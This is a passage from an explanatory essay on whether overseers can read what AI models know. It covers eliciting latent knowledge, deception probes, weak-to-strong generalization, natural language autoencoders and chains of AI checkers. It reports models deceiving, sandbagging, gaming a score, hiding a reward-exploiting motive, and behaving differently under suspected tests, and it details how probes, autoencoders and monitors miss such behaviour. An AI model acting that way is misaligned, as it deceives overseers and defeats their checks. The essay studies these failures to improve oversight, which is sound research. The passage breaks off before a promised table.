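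An experiment with a much simpler question shows how misleading such a tie can be. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, gave models a secret value, 0 or 1, to report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. He trained probes to detect the true value, but only on conversations with allies, where the true value is also the answer the model is supposed to give. He scored the probes by AUROC, which is 1 if a probe ranks every pair of cases correctly, 0.5 for chance performance and 0 if it ranks every pair backwards. On conversations with rivals, the probe for one model scored 0.006.

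That score alone does not show that the model had erased the truth, because a probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations. Jayabahu notes that the second probe had about twice as many examples and may have been reading a copy of the secret value, which was in the prompt. In another test, two probes that were both perfect on new conversations with allies scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same conversations with rivals. Checking the probes on more conversations with allies would not have revealed this difference.

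Jayabahu could fix the problem because he knew the true value in every conversation. The equivalent fix in the vault would require correct labels for hidden thefts, which the overseer doesn't have.

### When the concepts do not match

A model's ontology is the set of things and categories it uses to represent the world. The ontology problem arises when these differ from the ones people use. A person might think of the diamond as in the vault, in a robber's bag or out of the country, while the predictor records what is at each point in space. Translation is easy in this case, because the reporter only has to find the point that contains the diamond and determine which of those places the point is in.

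Other mismatches would be harder to overcome. A predictor might represent the world as fields rather than objects, or make long-term predictions from principles that describe societies without mentioning individual people. Christiano and colleagues worry most about messy mismatches, where a person might not recognise the model's categories as categories.

The mismatch makes a bad reporter more likely because it makes honest reporting harder. A direct translator needs rules that link the model's terms to human ones, and these rules may get longer and slower to apply as the two sets of terms become less alike. A human simulator needs only the predicted video and a model of how people think, neither of which gets more complicated when the predictor does. If training tends to find the simpler of two reporters that do equally well, it will produce a human simulator once the predictor's concepts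 differ enough from human ones.

AlphaZero's concepts overlap with human ones, which suggests that translation will often be short. But because this depends on the overlap, the method is least promising for models that share few concepts with people, which are the models people most need it for.

### Remedies and counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues tested ideas with a game. A builder proposes a way to train the reporter, and a breaker describes a conceivable situation in which that method would produce a dishonest reporter. One such situation defeats the proposal, however unlikely it seems, because the researchers wanted a method that would work no matter how capable models became.

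The first proposed remedies improve the training data. A person could operate the vault, secretly tamper with the camera and then label the case truthfully. A reporter that simulated an ordinary observer would get such cases wrong, but one that simulated an observer who checked for every trick a person could think of would get them right. That second reporter would still miss an attack that relied on physics unknown to people.

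AI assistants could help people learn the missing physics. This could fail if training discovers useful patterns much more easily than anyone can explain them, because human understanding would then lag behind the predictor. A more speculative idea is to search directly for the changes to people's picture of the world that would let them predict best. But the resulting picture may have no part that corresponds to a diamond, which brings back the ontology problem.

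Other remedies change training to favour the honest reporter, even though both reporters fit the data. ARC offered prizes for further ideas in early 2022 and received 197 proposals. One of them, described in ARC's *ELK prize results*, involves a thief who puts up a screen showing a false picture. In repeated attempts the screen goes up faster and faster, until it goes up between two frames of the video. A human simulator would suddenly switch from "stolen" to "safe", although the world had barely changed, so engineers could penalise abrupt changes of answer. But the predictor may not store similar situations as similar activations. If it keeps a list of sentences, for example, adding the word "not" barely alters the list but greatly changes its meaning.

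| Remedy | Why it might favour honesty | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Penalise complicated reporters | Translating a few concepts may be simpler than modelling a person | With strange enough concepts, the person is simpler |
| Penalise slow reporters | A translator can reuse the predictor's work | Simulating human judgement may be quick in every training case |
| Penalise reporters that wait for the predicted video | The predictor works out the theft before the picture | It may be clear that people will be fooled before it is clear whether the thief will strike |
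| Reward answers that help another AI system | True answers contain useful information | The reporter can hide a code in answers that people cannot check |
| Train reporters for a series of ever stronger predictors | Staying honest may take only small changes | A predictor may adopt a new way of predicting, for which a human simulator is easier to add |

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes telling a model during training how good the oversight of each example was, then asking it, once deployed, to behave as if an ideal evaluator were watching. ARC had considered a similar idea among the contest entries and objected that a model might learn to imitate an evaluator who was only somewhat better than those in training, or behave unpredictably when given a quality label that no training example had.

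These counterexamples show that nobody has a method that rules out a human simulator, not that ordinary training would produce one. Christiano put the chance that such a method exists at perhaps 50%. ARC's later attempt, mechanistic anomaly detection, is now mostly on hold. Experiments on existing models can at least show how often the easy methods fail.

### Lie detectors on unfamiliar lies

Early results with probes were encouraging. Natarajan and colleagues report that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained a probe on simple facts and that it detected much more realistic deception with AUROCs above 0.96. In one case a model hid insider trading, and in another a model deliberately did badly on a test. But Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues stressed that such probes were not yet robust, according to *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026).

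Natarajan and colleagues then tried the same kind of probe on ten sets of deceptive and honest replies from Gemma 2 9B, a fairly small model. The average score was 0.689, and it was 0.374 on one set where models were pressured to contradict facts they knew. When they trained a separate probe on each set, nine of the ten scored at least 0.993. The activations contained enough information to tell the replies apart, but the direction that worked for one kind of deception often failed for another.

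They also trained 2,000 probes with different settings. The wording of the honest and deceptive instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance, and the choice of layer accounted for 2.7%. Picking the best instructions for each set raised the average to 0.797, but this selection used the correct labels.

Al Zami and colleagues studied a harder case, in which a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question although earlier tests showed that it knows. A standard probe scored 0.12 on such replies from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The same kind of probe, trained on a different layer, ranked the lies well but caught none of them at the usual alarm threshold.

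Even a high score here may be weak evidence of what the model believes. Nearly all the lies were denials of knowledge, so a rule that flags every such denial scores 0.916 without using any information from inside the model. The researchers therefore compared lies with honest replies that used exactly the same words, "I do not know the answer."

For this comparison they built a probe for knowledge instead of deception. They took 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as unrecorded details of real places, and wrote the same denials after every question. The difference between the two groups' average activations gave a direction for knowing the answer. This direction separated lies from identically worded honest replies on two models, narrowly separated them on a third and failed on a fourth. This is probably the closest anyone has come to reading the one fact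 that matters in such a case, but the two groups of questions also differed in topic and form, and a program given only their text could tell them apart 95% of the time.

When set to falsely flag 1% of honest replies, none of the six detectors tested this way caught more than 47% of the lies on any model. Suppose one reply in 10,000 is a lie. Out of a million replies, a detector that caught 47% of lies would flag 47 of the 100 lies and about 10,000 honest replies, so only about one flag in 200 would be correct. Such a detector might help people choose which replies to investigate, but it would not justify trusting the replies it didn't flag.

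Better training data may help a good deal. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) trained probes on deceptive text in a range of styles and got average scores of 0.979 to 0.983 on styles the probes had not seen. Kumar concludes that the usual training examples are too narrow and that probes have no basic flaw. This is good evidence that probes can handle new styles, but a new kind of lie is a bigger change than a new style, and a lie about something people cannot check is a much bigger one.

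### Easy labels for hard questions

Engineers can also train the model to state its belief instead of reading it from outside. People would label the easy cases and hope that the model answers the hard ones truthfully. In 2023, Burns and colleagues proposed a way to study this with existing models, which they called weak-to-strong generalization. A weak model stands in for the people. Researchers train a stronger model on the weak model's labels, including the mistakes, and test whether the stronger model outperforms the weak one.

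The usual score is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (strong model's best accuracy − teacher's accuracy),

where the best accuracy comes from training the strong model on correct labels. On one task in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), the weak model was right 83.8% of the time and the strong model's best was 93.4%. A student that reached 88.6% would have a PGR of 4.8/9.6, or 0.5. A student that copied its teacher perfectly, as a human simulator copies people, would score 0.

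In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two researchers spent seven days on four promising methods and reached a PGR of 0.23 with two small models. Copies of Anthropic's language model Claude then worked for a total of 800 hours and reached 0.97. But The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the gains vanished in production, and Anthropic says the copies sometimes gamed the score in ways it had not anticipated. The copies could improve their methods only because a server with the correct answers repeatedly returned their PGR, which nobody can calculate when people are the weak teachers.

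*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) shows that, in its mathematical framework, briefly training a strong model on biased labels does not generally lead to the truth, even with unlimited data.

People can also supply correct labels for easy questions only. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) describes a continuing disagreement about how well this works. Hase and colleagues (2024) found that training on easy questions worked almost as well as training on hard ones, but others have found that hard examples help much more.

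Human labels may not even be necessary. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a method that searches for labels that all reflect a single concept, according to the model. A version of Claude 4 Sonnet trained this way did about as well on average as one trained with human labels. It was better at chat and safety but worse at mathematics and coding.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that the usual tests are too easy. In those tests no feature stands out more than truth, the training examples are balanced, and the model can answer every question. When they built tests without these advantages, no method did reliably well, whether it used labels for easy questions or no labels. Their first challenge, that another feature may stand out more than truth, matters most for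 the vault, because what a person would say could easily be such a feature.

### Success without an answer key

Suppose two reporters, a human simulator and a direct translator, judge the same 1,000 plans for the vault. People judge 990 of the plans correctly, but hidden tampering fools them on the other ten. The human simulator agrees with people on all 1,000 plans, while the direct translator agrees with them on only 990. Anyone who chose the reporter that agreed more often with people would choose the human simulator, which misses every hidden theft.

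Christiano and colleagues use a different standard, under which a reporter fails if it gives an answer that the model clearly knows is worse than another. They don't formally define knowing, but they describe strong signs of it. For example, the model may correctly predict that the camera will show a diamond because a fake has replaced the real one, while the reporter says the real diamond is still there.

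Researchers can test for such failures using cases where they know the answer but the people who label the training data do not. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a secret, such as the user's gender, but deny knowing it. The most effective way to uncover the secrets was to write the opening words of a reply and let the model continue, which does not involve reading activations.

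Even in cases they arrange themselves, researchers may be wrong about what the model believes. Al Zami and colleagues cite a finding by Cooney and colleagues (2026) that models trained to lie often do not hold the beliefs they are supposed to be denying. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) identifies similar problems in other tests. One test cast Gemini 2.5 Pro as a Secret Service agent guarding a secure facility, and the president asked whether there had been a breach. Gemini answered with a scene that included stage directions, so it may have been writing fiction rather than trying to deceive anyone. When the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different model, it seemed to believe this. A lie detector that flagged nothing in these cases might be working properly.

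A well-designed test can show that a reporter is not a direct translator more easily than it can show that it is one. If researchers secretly remove the diamond, the predictor clearly takes the removal into account, and the reporter still says the diamond is safe, then the reporter is not a direct translator. A reporter that correctly reports the theft could be a direct translator, or it could be simulating someone clever enough to see through that trick. Harder tests can rule out simulations of cleverer people, but only for tricks that the researchers can think of or later discover.

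## How much is lost when a machine concept is put in human terms?

A linear probe tests for one thing chosen in advance. An overseer who doesn't know what to look for needs a description of whatever an activation contains, in words that people already have. Such a description has to leave things out. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a text of 500 tokens can carry at most about 7,800 bits, while an activation of 5,000 numbers stored at 16 bits each takes up 80,000. Most of the difference may be noise, but an overseer needs some way to check.

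### From activation to text and back

The best-developed method for producing such descriptions is Anthropic's natural language autoencoder (NLA), introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026). An NLA consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives one activation and writes an explanation of it in English. The reconstructor receives only the explanation and tries to rebuild the activation.

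Training tries to reduce the reconstruction error, or loss:

*L* = average of |*a* − *r*(*z*)|²,

where *a* is an activation, *z* is the verbalizer's explanation of it, and *r*(*z*) is the activation that the reconstructor builds from *z*. To make the loss easier to interpret, the researchers convert it into the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − *L* / (average of |*a* − *ā*|²),

where *ā* is the average activation. If activations lie at an average squared distance of 0.5 from *ā*, and the reconstructions have an average squared error of 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. Always guessing *ā* would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. The researchers first scale every activation to the same length, so the score ignores anything that a model encodes in the length.

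A fresh copy of a language model writes nonsense when it receives an activation in place of a word, so the researchers began with a warm start. They asked Claude Opus 4.5 to guess what a model would be "thinking about" at the point where each of a set of text snippets broke off. They then trained the verbalizer to produce these guesses from activations, and the reconstructor to produce activations from the guesses. This gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4.

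After that, the guesses were no longer needed. The verbalizer wrote several explanations of each activation, and training made it more likely to write the ones that led to better reconstructions. The reconstructor learned from the same explanations. By the end of training, the FVE had reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This objective does not require the text to be readable or true. When the researchers trained without the warm start, some runs produced garbled text even as the FVE rose. The warm start and a penalty for drifting too far from it keep the explanations in recognisable English. The two models could still have developed a private code within that English, so the researchers checked for this by paraphrasing explanations, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, which suggests that the reconstructor relies on the ordinary meaning of the words.

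### What an average score hides

An explanation can have a high FVE and still omit something serious. Suppose an activation consists of two independent numbers. One represents the topic of the conversation and has a variance of 99. The other is +1 when the model is about to delete a file and −1 when it isn't, each half the time, so it has a variance of 1. An explanation that describes the topic perfectly but omits the deletion has an average squared error of 1 out of a total variance of 100, so its FVE is 0.99. An overseer reading it still couldn't tell whether the model was about to delete a file. An explanation that mentioned only the deletion would let the overseer tell every time, but its FVE would be 0.01.

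Rare signals contribute even less variance. A number that is 10 on one input in 10,000 and 0 on all the others has a variance of about 0.01, a hundredth of the deletion signal's, although it is ten times as large when it appears. Training on ordinary text would therefore barely reward a verbalizer for mentioning it, and the behaviour that overseers worry about most is likely to be rare.

The NLAs at Anthropic leave 20–40% of the variance unexplained, 20 to 40 times as much as in the file example. This percentage doesn't measure how much of what matters is lost, because the FVE would be the same whether the missing part was irrelevant or included the one fact that decides what the model does.

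The score can also fail to reflect useful information in an explanation. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, describe an activation that is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. An explanation that correctly calls it horizontal eliminates half the possibilities. But the reconstructor must make a single guess, and either left or right will be badly wrong half the time. Its average error is no lower than without the explanation, so training doesn't reward the verbalizer for the information.

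### Editing an explanation to change behaviour

Researchers can test an explanation more directly by changing it and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes to match. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model usually ended the second line with "rabbit", and the explanation of its activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese" in the explanation. They ran both versions through the reconstructor, subtracted the original result from the edited one to get a direction *d*, and changed the model's activation at the line break as follows:

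*a* → *a* + α|*a*| *d*/|*d*|,

where α sets the strength of the change. When α was large enough, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings.

The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd, such as one about a mouse in the house of a cat. That success rate is good evidence that the explanation had picked up something the model was using, but poor evidence that it was complete. Anything missing from both versions cancels out in the subtraction, and the model keeps the rest of its original activation. When the researchers instead replaced the whole activation with the one built from the edited text, Opus 4.6 did not change its rhyme.

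The edit might also have made the word "mouse" more likely without changing any plan. Another experiment makes this less plausible. A user asked for an odd number, but according to the model's instructions, even numbers would earn a reward, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and used the resulting direction in the same way. Odd answers became more common, even though the edit did not mention any particular answer. But the original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

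An explanation can also be useful even if it is incomplete. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one such conversation, the explanations mentioned Russian well before the reply and before any obvious clue in the prompt. The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

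### Unspoken suspicions and a hidden motive

Models may behave better than usual when they suspect a test, and they may not mention the suspicion. To look for such suspicions, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues generated explanations for 50 random tokens in each of the model's transcripts and flagged the transcript if any explanation referred to an evaluation. They flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never voiced a suspicion. For comparison, they flagged 2 of 50 transcripts (4%) from Anthropic's internal use of its coding assistant, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

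The 5% threshold is hard to interpret. Because there were only 50 coding transcripts, the true rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 14%. The flagging rule also magnifies rare mentions. If one explanation in 1,000 referred to a test by mistake, the rule would flag about 5% of transcripts. Some evaluations were well above 5%, though. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives a rate of 26% on a standard coding benchmark and 16% on a test of destructive behaviour, compared with less than 1% in ordinary conversations with users.

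The researchers checked whether the measure responded as it should. Rewriting prompts to look more like real requests lowered the rate or left it unchanged on all eleven evaluations they tried. Adding a direction associated with being tested to the model's activations raised the rate on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered the rate. They conclude that the measure can be used to compare evaluations, but not to determine how strongly the model believes it is being tested.

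The NLA can also miss suspicions that the model states openly. In an evaluation where the model has an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, the NLA flagged fewer transcripts than a simple reading of what the model had written. The 50 explained tokens often fell outside the passage where the model said it suspected a test, and even the explanations of tokens right next to such a passage did not mention the suspicion. An overseer should therefore be cautious about treating the absence of a flag as evidence that the model suspects nothing. Explaining every token would help, but each explanation takes hundreds of tokens to write, so this becomes impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens.

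NLAs also helped in an audit of a model with a known hidden motive. Researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit supposed flaws in the reward models that score replies during training, and to conceal this. For example, it added chocolate to recipes because it had learned that reward models gave such recipes higher scores. Anthropic reports that an AI auditor with an NLA found the underlying motive 12–15% of the time without seeing the training data. The auditor succeeded less than 3% of the time without an NLA, even with other interpretability tools.

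This is a big improvement, but an audit that finds nothing would still be weak evidence that the motive is absent. Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has such a motive, and an audit would detect it 15% of the time and never raise a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the chance falls only to about 8.6%. The choice of layer also matters, since explanations from an NLA trained on a later layer included some of the model's odd habits but not the motive behind them.

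### Fluent but false details

Confabulation means filling an explanation with plausible details that are not true. In the rhyme experiment, the explanation quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. Mistakes about the input are easy to catch because people can read it, but the same explanations also describe the model's plans and beliefs, which people cannot check this way.

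Claims about themes are more reliable than claims about details. *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders to Initialization?* (Zhang and Turner, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's natural language autoencoder (NLA) for Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about a text's theme were plausible, compared with 28% of claims about particular people or things and 24% of claims about details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that a claim was more likely to be true if it appeared in the explanations of several nearby tokens. They recommend reading explanations for recurring themes and confirming anything important by another method.

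Smaller models seem to do worse. Lek and colleagues examined four NLAs that Anthropic had released for openly available models and found that the text the model had read contradicted or did not support between 76% and 93% of the claims. One text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, and the explanation gave three other names. The percentages probably overstate how many claims were false, because a correct statement about what the model expected next could also count as unsupported. The explanations still carried a lot of information, since another AI model that saw only the explanation could pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

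A false detail can help the reconstructor if it suggests the right theme. One explanation of a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage did not mention, but the name still pointed to Korean history. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims from explanations, removing true ones hurt the reconstruction most, but removing relevant false ones hurt it more than removing irrelevant ones.

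It is unclear whether training makes confabulation worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the confabulation rate stayed roughly flat as the FVE rose. Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models and found that unsupported claims and writing faults increased with the FVE. The two groups used different models and different AI judges, and either difference might explain the disagreement.

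Zhang and Turner tested the link between truth and reconstruction more directly by changing the warm start. They trained one NLA in the usual way. For another, they asked Claude to write guesses in which every statement was false.

| Guesses used in the warm start | FVE after training | Plausible claims after training |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's best guesses | 0.70 | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false guesses | 0.68 | 0.7% |

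The two NLAs reconstructed activations almost equally well, although one made more than ten times as many plausible claims as the other. Training also lowered the plausibility of the normal NLA's claims, from 21% after the warm start to 7.6%. Part of the reason may be that even Claude's false guesses nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly. An NLA trained only on the paragraph about the last token reached an FVE of 0.67, so the other paragraphs could be nonsense without lowering the score much.

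The experiment used one small model and a fifth of Anthropic's training data. Anthropic's much larger NLA produced more plausible claims despite a lower FVE of 0.61. That is some reason to hope larger models confabulate less, but it also confirms that a higher FVE does not mean a more truthful explanation.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that this is a problem with the criterion itself. Successful reconstruction shows that a text contains enough information to identify an activation, but not that it describes the activation correctly. A library's shelf mark similarly identifies a book without describing its plot.

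Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested this distinction by using an NLA's own reconstructor to see which of two explanations led to a reconstruction closer to the real activation. The correct explanation did better than explanations from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. But it did better than the same explanation with one claim changed to a false one only 60.2% of the time. With 35 explanations and a standard error of 6.7 percentage points, this is not clearly better than guessing.

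Denamganaï treats the result as an upper limit on what a person could do, since the judge could compare each reconstruction with the real activation, which a person cannot read. But he assumed the NLA's original explanation was true. If most of its claims were already false, changing one more would make little difference to its overall accuracy, and the test would be less informative than it seems.

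Better training may reduce confabulation. Lek and colleagues changed the reward so that an explanation earns credit for narrowing down the possible activations, even if it does not improve the reconstructor's single best guess. In the example of the four directions, "horizontal" would earn credit. On the three models they tested, the share of unsupported or contradicted claims fell from 78–84% to 61–73% with little loss of useful information, but most claims still had no support in the text.

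### What sparse autoencoders leave out

A sparse autoencoder, the tool that Bricken and colleagues used to extract features from a small language model, does not write sentences. It breaks an activation into a sum:

*a* = *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *e*,

where *b* is a fixed starting point, each *d* is a direction learned from many activations, and each *f* measures how strongly that direction is present. Most of the *f*s are zero, so a person has to look at only a few directions at a time. The leftover *e* is whatever the listed directions fail to capture.

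Information can be lost at two stages. Some of it stays in *e*, which people can calculate exactly for any activation but see only as another list of numbers. More may be lost when somebody gives a direction a label that does not quite fit, such as "chocolate in recipes". An FVE based on *e* measures only the first loss. The score also has the same weakness here as it does for NLAs, because even a small *e* may contain the number that matters.

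Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a sparse autoencoder is probably less able to invent things than an NLA, because it only performs simple operations on the activation, while an NLA's verbalizer is a whole language model that can add its own guesses. But a sparse autoencoder can only report concepts in its fixed list. In the audit of the Haiku model, it had features for individual habits, including the chocolate one, but none for the idea of exploiting reward models, and it did not reliably help the auditor.

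### Simplified models on unfamiliar inputs

One way to test whether a leftover matters is to run the model without it. If the model behaves as before, the leftover seems unimportant. But this test can mislead, as Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues showed in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023). They trained small transformers to complete sequences of nested brackets, then simplified the lists of numbers that determine where a model's attention goes, keeping only the four directions with the most variance.

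On familiar patterns of brackets, the simplified network made nearly the same predictions as the original. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified version often disagreed with it. Anyone who studied only the simplified version would have underestimated how well the original handled new patterns.

A different simplification, which made the network attend only to the item it had rated highest, failed in the opposite direction. It matched the original network on most tests but did slightly better on brackets nested more deeply than any in training. That error would be more dangerous for an overseer, because the simplified model would make the real one look more reliable than it was.

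Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in larger networks trained on Java to predict computer code. The simplified versions matched these networks less closely on JavaScript, PHP and Go. They suggest that some features account for little of the variance in training but become important in new situations. If so, the risk in the file example is real. All of these networks were tiny by current standards, and the researchers simplified only one part at a time, so the size of the gap in a modern language model is unknown.

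### Predicting the effect of a change

An explanation of a model's behaviour should help people predict what the model would do in a slightly different situation. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether interpretability tools do this for natural behaviour, rather than behaviour researchers had deliberately trained into a model. Several members of the team had also worked on NLAs.

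A system called CHIVE collects 30 responses from a model to each of many prompts and looks for unexpected behaviour. An AI investigator then makes 5 to 15 edits to the prompt and measures how often the behaviour occurs after each one. In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a function called randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 responses, it said that randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 9, when the correct range is 2 to 11. When the investigator renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the mistake occurred in one of 30 responses, which suggests that the original names had misled the model.

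Karvonen and colleagues used the results of these experiments to score predictions by another AI model, Claude Opus 4.8. They gave it the original transcript and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. The correct answer was "yes" if the edit had changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points and "no" if the change was 15 points or less. In some runs, Opus 4.8 could also use an NLA, a sparse autoencoder or an activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions about activations.

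None of the three tools improved its predictions. This held for two target models and for predictors from three companies. The researchers also had an AI system spend a night looking for better ways to use the tools, but it found none.

The tools sometimes gave useful clues. In the randomNum case, the NLA's explanation mentioned a random integer "between min and max", which helped the predictor see that the names caused the behaviour. But in other cases the output was misleading or left out the relevant information, and the gains and losses cancelled out. The explanations usually mentioned both the feature that the edit changed and the behaviour, but seldom connected them. The NLA explanations explicitly identified the feature as the cause for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

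The tools may still be useful despite this result. The prompt already contained the cause of each behaviour, so a capable reader had a good chance of finding it without looking inside the model. The tools may help an overseer more when the cause is hidden, as it was in the audit of the Haiku model. The behaviours in CHIVE were also mostly simple, and nobody knows how well a perfect tool would have done.

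However, overseers most need these tools when they cannot check the answer by experiment, and CHIVE is one of the few tests that resemble this use and have known answers. In a summary of the work, Karvonen and colleagues advise treating causal claims based on such tools as only suggestive. They also re-examined the four case studies in the NLA paper, including the one about replies in Russian. In each case, Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone. The NLA may still have saved the original investigators time, but its contribution is hard to judge without knowing what they would have guessed on their own.

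### When an approximation is good enough

Whether an approximation is good enough depends on the decision it informs. If engineers want ideas about what went wrong, an explanation that is usually false in its details can still be useful, because they can test the ideas and discard the bad ones. If they want an alarm to trigger an investigation, they can accept a rough explanation as long as they know how often it misses real cases. Approval requires much more, because the overseer has to know that nothing the explanation leaves out would change the decision.

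In a simple case, it can be proved that what an explanation leaves out does not change a model's decision. Suppose a model acts whenever *w* · *a* is greater than 0, where *w* is a known direction of length 1. If the reconstruction of *a* gives a value of 5 and the leftover has a length of 2, the leftover can change the value by at most 2. The true value is therefore between 3 and 7, and the model will act whatever the leftover contains. If the reconstruction had given 1, the true value could be anywhere from −1 to 3, and the explanation would not show whether the model will act. This test uses the size of the leftover for one particular decision rather than an average. In a large language model, however, a single direction that determines an action is usually not known, and later layers can amplify small differences.

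Overseers can more easily find evidence that an approximation is inadequate than evidence that it is good enough. If replacing an activation with a reconstruction made from an explanation changes what the model does, the explanation has left out something the model was using. If two explanations lead to equally good reconstructions but contradict each other, the reconstruction score is not a reason to believe either. An explanation also fails if people who read it predict the model's behaviour no better than people who have only the transcript. The predictions should include situations unlike those that produced the explanation, since the simplified bracket networks failed only on new patterns and depths.

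For a machine-only concept, the last of these tests should use human readers, because an AI reader may get more from a phrase than a person does. Lek and colleagues used AI models to read the explanations, as did Karvonen and colleagues. Schut and colleagues offered a rough phrase for one of AlphaZero's concepts. Any strong player would understand the phrase, but it is unlikely to help them find AlphaZero's move in a new position. If players predicted no more moves with the phrase than without it, the phrase would have lost what made the concept useful, and overseers would need better words or some other way of learning the concept.

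## Can AI systems be trusted to explain other AI systems?

If people cannot find words for a concept, they can ask an AI system to find them. Much of the work on explanations already relies on this. In a natural language autoencoder, for example, language models write the descriptions and judge their accuracy. An AI explainer may understand a strange concept much better than any person does. But someone who cannot follow the system under study usually cannot check the explanation either, so they need another reason to believe it.

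### A chain of explainers

The usual proposal is to build trust in stages. People start with a modest system that they can check thoroughly. They use it to help check a somewhat stronger system, use that one to help check a third, and continue until they reach a system they could not have checked alone.

An early version is iterated amplification, which Paul Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei proposed in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018). A person takes a question that is too hard to answer directly, breaks it into easier ones, passes these to copies of a model and combines the answers. Engineers then train a new model to give the combined answer in one step, and the person uses copies of that model in the next round. Suppose the first model can read one page and the person can combine ten short answers. The first round then covers ten pages, the second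 100 and the third 1,000, although the person never combines more than ten answers at once.

Breaking a question into easier ones suits a computation that is too large for a person to check as a whole, but it may not suit a concept that nobody has. Someone has to think of the easier questions, and an idea that people cannot state may not break down into questions they are able to state.

For a chain to work, each checker must notice the faults that matter in the system above it and report them accurately, in a form that the next user can act on. It must also test whether the stronger system is a reliable checker, because that system will check the next one, and a model that is excellent at chemistry could still be a poor judge of another model.

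Suppose each link in a chain works 95% of the time and the links fail independently. A chain of five works only if every link does, so it would work about 77% of the time (0.95⁵). A chain of ten would work about 60% of the time. For a chain of five to work 95% of the time, each link would have to work about 99% of the time.

Suppose that all five links fail on the same 5% of cases, perhaps because none of the models represents a certain kind of danger. The chain is then right 95% of the time, which looks better than 77%. But in the other 5% of cases, no check contradicts another, so people receive five approvals and no warning. That 5% may also grow if engineers train the strongest system to get the checkers' approval, because training will favour whatever all the checkers miss.

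Adding more checkers does not help when they all make the same errors. If three checkers were each right 95% of the time and failed independently, their majority verdict would be wrong only about 0.7% of the time. If they shared all their errors, it would be wrong 5% of the time, the same as a single checker. Real AI judges seem to be closer to sharing all their errors. *SLMJury* (2026) tested how well language models judge whether answers are correct. The best single judge was right 89.55% of the time, and the best jury of three was right 89.61% of the time. Three judges of that accuracy with independent errors would have reached about 97%.

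Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) describe one such shared error in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*. Three OpenAI models judged another model's analyses of security flaws in code and could see a reference answer for each case. One analysis attributed an overflow to a mechanism that could not have caused it. All three judges accepted this analysis, but two human reviewers rejected it.

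### How far can a weaker system oversee a stronger one?

The 95% in these examples is invented. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure such figures and to work out how many links a chain should have. They treat each link as a game between a Guard, which tries to maintain oversight, and a usually stronger Houdini, which tries to defeat it. Each player has a rating on the Elo scale. If the Guard's rating is *G* and the Houdini's is *H*, the Guard wins with probability

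*p* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)).

Equal ratings give 50%, and a Houdini that is 400 points ahead leaves the Guard with 1/11, or about 9%.

A model's rating in a game depends on its general ability, which Engels and colleagues measured using Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on models' answers. They assume that the game rating stays flat until the model is able enough to play properly, then rises in a straight line with general ability, and goes flat again once the model plays as well as the game allows. The slope of the rise shows how much a model improves as a Guard or Houdini when its general ability increases.

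They used four games. The last column shows how often they estimate oversight would succeed, with the best number of links, if the target's general ability were 400 points above the first trusted Guard's.
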